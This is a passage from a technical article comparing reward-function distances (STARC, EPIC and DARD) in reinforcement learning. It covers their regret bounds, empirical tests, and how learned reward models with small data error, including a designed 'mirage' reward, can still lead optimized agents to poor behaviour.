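Skalse and Abate also use half the L2 distance in their work on wrong models of the demonstrator. For two points on the unit sphere, this equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them, so orthogonal rewards (those at right angles) are about 0.71 apart. Skalse and Abate instead describe a value near 0.5 as a sign that two rewards are roughly orthogonal.

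### Why both demands hold

With one decision and three actions, we can find the constants. Write a policy as its list of probabilities p, and let s₁ and s₂ be the standardized rewards. Suppose the agent switches from p to q, and q is at least as good under s₂, so (p − q)·s₂ ≤ 0. Then the loss under s₁ is

(p − q)·s₁ ≤ (p − q)·(s₁ − s₂) ≤ √2 · 2d

because no two policies are more than √2 apart and s₁ and s₂ are 2d apart. To turn this into a share of the range, we divide by the range of s₁. Three numbers that sum to zero and whose squares sum to 1 have a range of at least √1.5, so Reg is at most 4d/√3, or about 2.31d.

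For the lower bound, we need two policies on which s₁ and s₂ disagree. The policies form a triangle, which contains a circle of diameter 0.82. If θ is at most 90 degrees, we take the two policies at the ends of the diameter perpendicular to s₂. They tie under s₂ but differ by 0.82 sin θ under s₁. If θ is larger, we take the diameter that runs along s₁. Moving from the end that s₁ ranks higher to the other end loses 0.82 under s₁ and does not lower the value under s₂. The range of s₁ is at most √2, so in both cases Reg is at least d/√3, or about 0.58d. For (3, 1, 0), these bounds put the worst loss between 0.11 and 0.44, and the actual worst loss is 0.33.

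The general proofs by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues follow the same plan. For soundness, a policy's value under s₁ and its value under s₂ differ by at most the largest difference between any entries of s₁ and s₂, divided by 1 − γ. A switch of policy that loses nothing under s₂ therefore loses at most twice that much under s₁. The range of J is a norm on the representatives, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so the scale changes the bound by at most a constant factor. For completeness, a ball inside the polytope of occupancy measures replaces the circle. Their written proof uses only pairs of policies that tie under R₂. This fails when the rewards are nearly opposite, because such a pair then nearly ties under R₁ too, but using the second choice of diameter fixes the proof.

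If two distances d and d' are both sound and complete, then L·d ≤ Reg ≤ U'·d', so d is at most U'/L times d', and likewise d' is at most U/L' times d. All such distances therefore agree up to constant factors. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. This is right in theory, but the factors can be large, and two distances that differ by a factor of up to 100 may rank the same learned rewards quite differently.

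### EPIC and DARD

Two earlier distances remove the effects of shaping and scale but not those of redistribution. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the first, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues wanted to judge learned rewards without training an agent on each one, because an agent may do badly due to either a bad reward or a bad training run.

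EPIC begins with the average reward for leaving each state, m(s) = E[R(s,A,S')], where the action A and the next state S' come from fixed distributions that ignore the environment's transitions. The representative of a reward is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γE[m(S)]

This is shaping with m as the potential, plus a constant. If someone has already shaped the reward with Φ, then m(s) is lower by Φ(s), up to a constant, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two representatives over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this property in benchmarks,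 where a stand-in that is close to the true reward and easier to evaluate could replace it in comparisons.

Since the formula ignores the transitions, so does the guarantee. In any environment with the same states, actions and discount, optimizing R₂ instead of R₁ loses at most

16K‖R₁‖₂ · EPIC(R₁, R₂) / (1−γ)

where K measures how much more often the optimal policies make some transition than the coverage distribution does. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid that have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. Their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent may slip, one of them makes it worthwhile to take a detour with a penalty of 1, to avoid the risk of falling into a "cliff" that costs 4.

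Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the bound extends to every pair of policies, but object that it compares the loss with the size of the reward instead of the range of J. Redistribution can make the size as large as we like without affecting J. Suppose one action leads to either of two terminal states with equal probability, and another gives zero reward. The two outcomes have rewards of 101 and −99 under R₁, and 99 and −101 under R₂. The first action's expected reward is 1 under R₁ and −1 under R₂, so the policy orders are opposite and the STARC distance is 1. But the EPIC distance is only 0.008 with uniform distributions over the three states and two actions and γ = 0.5, so EPIC is not sound.

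EPIC is not complete either. In the earlier example where two rewards swap the values 1 and 0.5, both rank policies the same way under every transition function, yet their EPIC distance is positive. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argue that no distance can give one in arbitrary environments. For example, if the next state is random regardless of the agent's action and rewards depend only on states, all policies are equally good under every reward, so regret is always zero.

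These objections matter less when the transitions are unknown. If the first action in the example always led to the first outcome, R₁ and R₂ would agree almost perfectly, so EPIC's small distance is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities. Someone who knows them should use STARC with those probabilities. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues recommend using the transitions of the environment where the reward will be used, and note that A^π requires only samples from that environment.

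Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raise a practical objection. EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward may give arbitrary values there because no such transition was in its training data. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment instead:

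C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')]

Here S' follows s and S'' follows s'. The last term pairs S' with S'', which may be unreachable from S'. Wulfe and colleagues accept this as a small error.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues criticize the same term because it depends on both s and s' in a way that no potential can. C(R) is therefore generally not a shaped version of R, and it is unclear whether C(R) even ranks policies as R does. They also give an example in which rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance. Their example draws the two states of a transition independently, whereas DARD's definition draws them together from a coverage distribution, but the same problem can occur under DARD's definition. Suppose that one action leads from the start to x and another to y, and that the agent then stays in the state it reached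 forever. C(R) for the move to x includes the reward for moving from y to x, which is impossible. DARD also has no published regret bound, so a small DARD distance carries no guarantee of low regret.

### How well the distances predict regret

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated point mass that must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by several methods, measured each one's EPIC distance from the true reward, and trained agents on each. Using transitions from a random policy, they computed a distance of 0.036 for a reward fitted by regression and 0.069 for one fitted to comparisons. Agents trained on these rewards had average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them averaged −27 and −31. The same pattern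 held after they moved the wall.

Wulfe and colleagues found cases where EPIC fails. In a simulated robot arm task, an agent trained on a regression reward had a return of 82.3, and one trained on a reward learned from comparisons had only 32.8. EPIC still placed the comparison reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the regression reward. DARD ordered them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the comparison reward and 0.050 for the regression reward. A hand-made reward that was correct on possible transitions and random on impossible ones was at distance 0.53 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. However, DARD mostly measures noise when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as in robot tasks with very short time steps.

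The largest comparison is by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, who generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. Two random rewards are almost always far apart, so they also interpolated between them in 16 steps to get closer pairs. They computed how strongly each of 223 distances correlated with regret. With the L2 norm throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC.

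The choice of norm also mattered. Among the STARC distances, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, although they are all equivalent up to constant factors. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance outside the STARC class that removes only shaping but weights each transition by its probability. The researchers suggest that this weighting has a similar effect to removing redistribution.

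The experiment measured only the regret of fully optimized policies, so these correlations do not test the guarantee itself. Optimizing either (3, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 2) gives no regret under the other, so any distance that tracks the whole policy order will look worse than it is.

Estimating a STARC distance from samples is also harder than the theory suggests. In the robot arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy at 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, but the correct value is 0. They estimated the distance between the true reward and its negative at 1.71, but the correct value is 2. They attribute these errors to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, but they were too inaccurate to bound regret.

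### Derivation: no distance for optimal policies alone

The STARC distance between (3, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 0) is 0.65, which seems too large if an agent will always find the optimum. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues leave open whether a weaker kind of regret would allow more permissive distances. The obvious candidate is the regret after full optimization. Let D(R₁, R₂) be the share of the range that an agent can lose by picking an optimal policy for one reward when the other is the true one, taking whichever direction is worse. D is zero exactly when the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

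No distance that obeys the triangle inequality can be both sound and complete for D. Take three rewards:

- R₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- R₂ = (1, 0.99, 0)
- R₃ = (0.99, 1, 0)

The first two have the same optimal policy, so D(R₁, R₂) = 0. If the true reward is R₂, optimizing R₃ loses only 0.01. But if the true reward is R₁, optimizing R₃ loses everything, so D(R₁, R₃) = 1. A sound and complete distance d would have to be zero between R₁ and R₂, at most 0.01/L between R₂ and R₃, and at least 1/U between R₁ and R₃. By the triangle inequality, 1/U ≤ 0.01/L. If we replace 0.99 with numbers ever closer to 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so no constants U and L satisfy the inequality for all of them.

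This happens because optimal policies change abruptly. The classes of (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) both contain rewards arbitrarily close to (3, 3, 0), so a distance that ignores differences within each class cannot separate the two classes.

A guarantee that depends on the true reward is still possible. If every average reward is wrong by at most e, then Q* is wrong by at most e/(1−γ). The optimal actions therefore stay the same if, in every state, the true Q* of the best action exceeds that of every other action by more than 2e/(1−γ). With a single decision, the factor 1−γ drops out, so errors below 0.5 cannot change the best action under (3, 2, 0).

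### Small errors on the data, large regret

The distances above compare rewards on all transitions, or on a distribution chosen to cover them. Training usually minimizes the average error on whatever data are available, and that error can be low even if optimizing the learned reward would be disastrous.

Gleave and colleagues designed such a reward. It equals the true reward in the maze except near one "mirage" state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely gets there, and an expert has no reason to go. The EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on the expert's transitions and 0.017 on a random policy's. Agents trained on the mirage reward had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. The distance was large (0.40) only on a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

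In the one-decision example, suppose that the true reward is (3, 2, 0) and that the data come from a policy that takes the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. A model that learns (3, 2, 10) has an average error of only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 on these data. But an agent that optimizes the learned reward always takes the third action, which is the worst one. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.97, but computing it requires the true reward of the third action, which the data barely cover.

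A low enough error does rule this out. If every action has probability at least q in the data and the average error is e, the errors of any two actions add up to at most e/q. The action with the highest learned reward is then worse than the true best by at most e/q. With q = 0.001, this bound is 10 for an error of 0.01, which guarantees nothing when the range is 3, and 0.3 for an error of 0.0003. The error needed therefore depends on the probability of the rarest action, so no single threshold is safe for all data sets. For a language model, most possible answers have a probability close to zero.

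The KL penalty from the previous section keeps the trained policy close to the original one, but it does not always prevent the failure. If the original policy is the one that produced the data and β = 1, the trained policy takes the third action 62% of the time, and the true value falls from 2.50 to 1.05. With β = 2, it takes the third action 4% of the time, and the true value rises slightly to 2.52. The designer cannot choose β safely without knowing how large the errors on rare answers are.

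Another response is to reweight the data towards what the trained policy actually does. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the estimation error of a reward model that is trained and used on the same distribution of answers, then extends the bound to a method with importance weights, which count an example more heavily if the new policy is more likely to produce it. In the example, this would make the error on the third action count for more as the policy shifts towards it. Reweighting cannot help with answers that never appear in the data, and the rarer an answer is, the fewer examples the method has to rely on.
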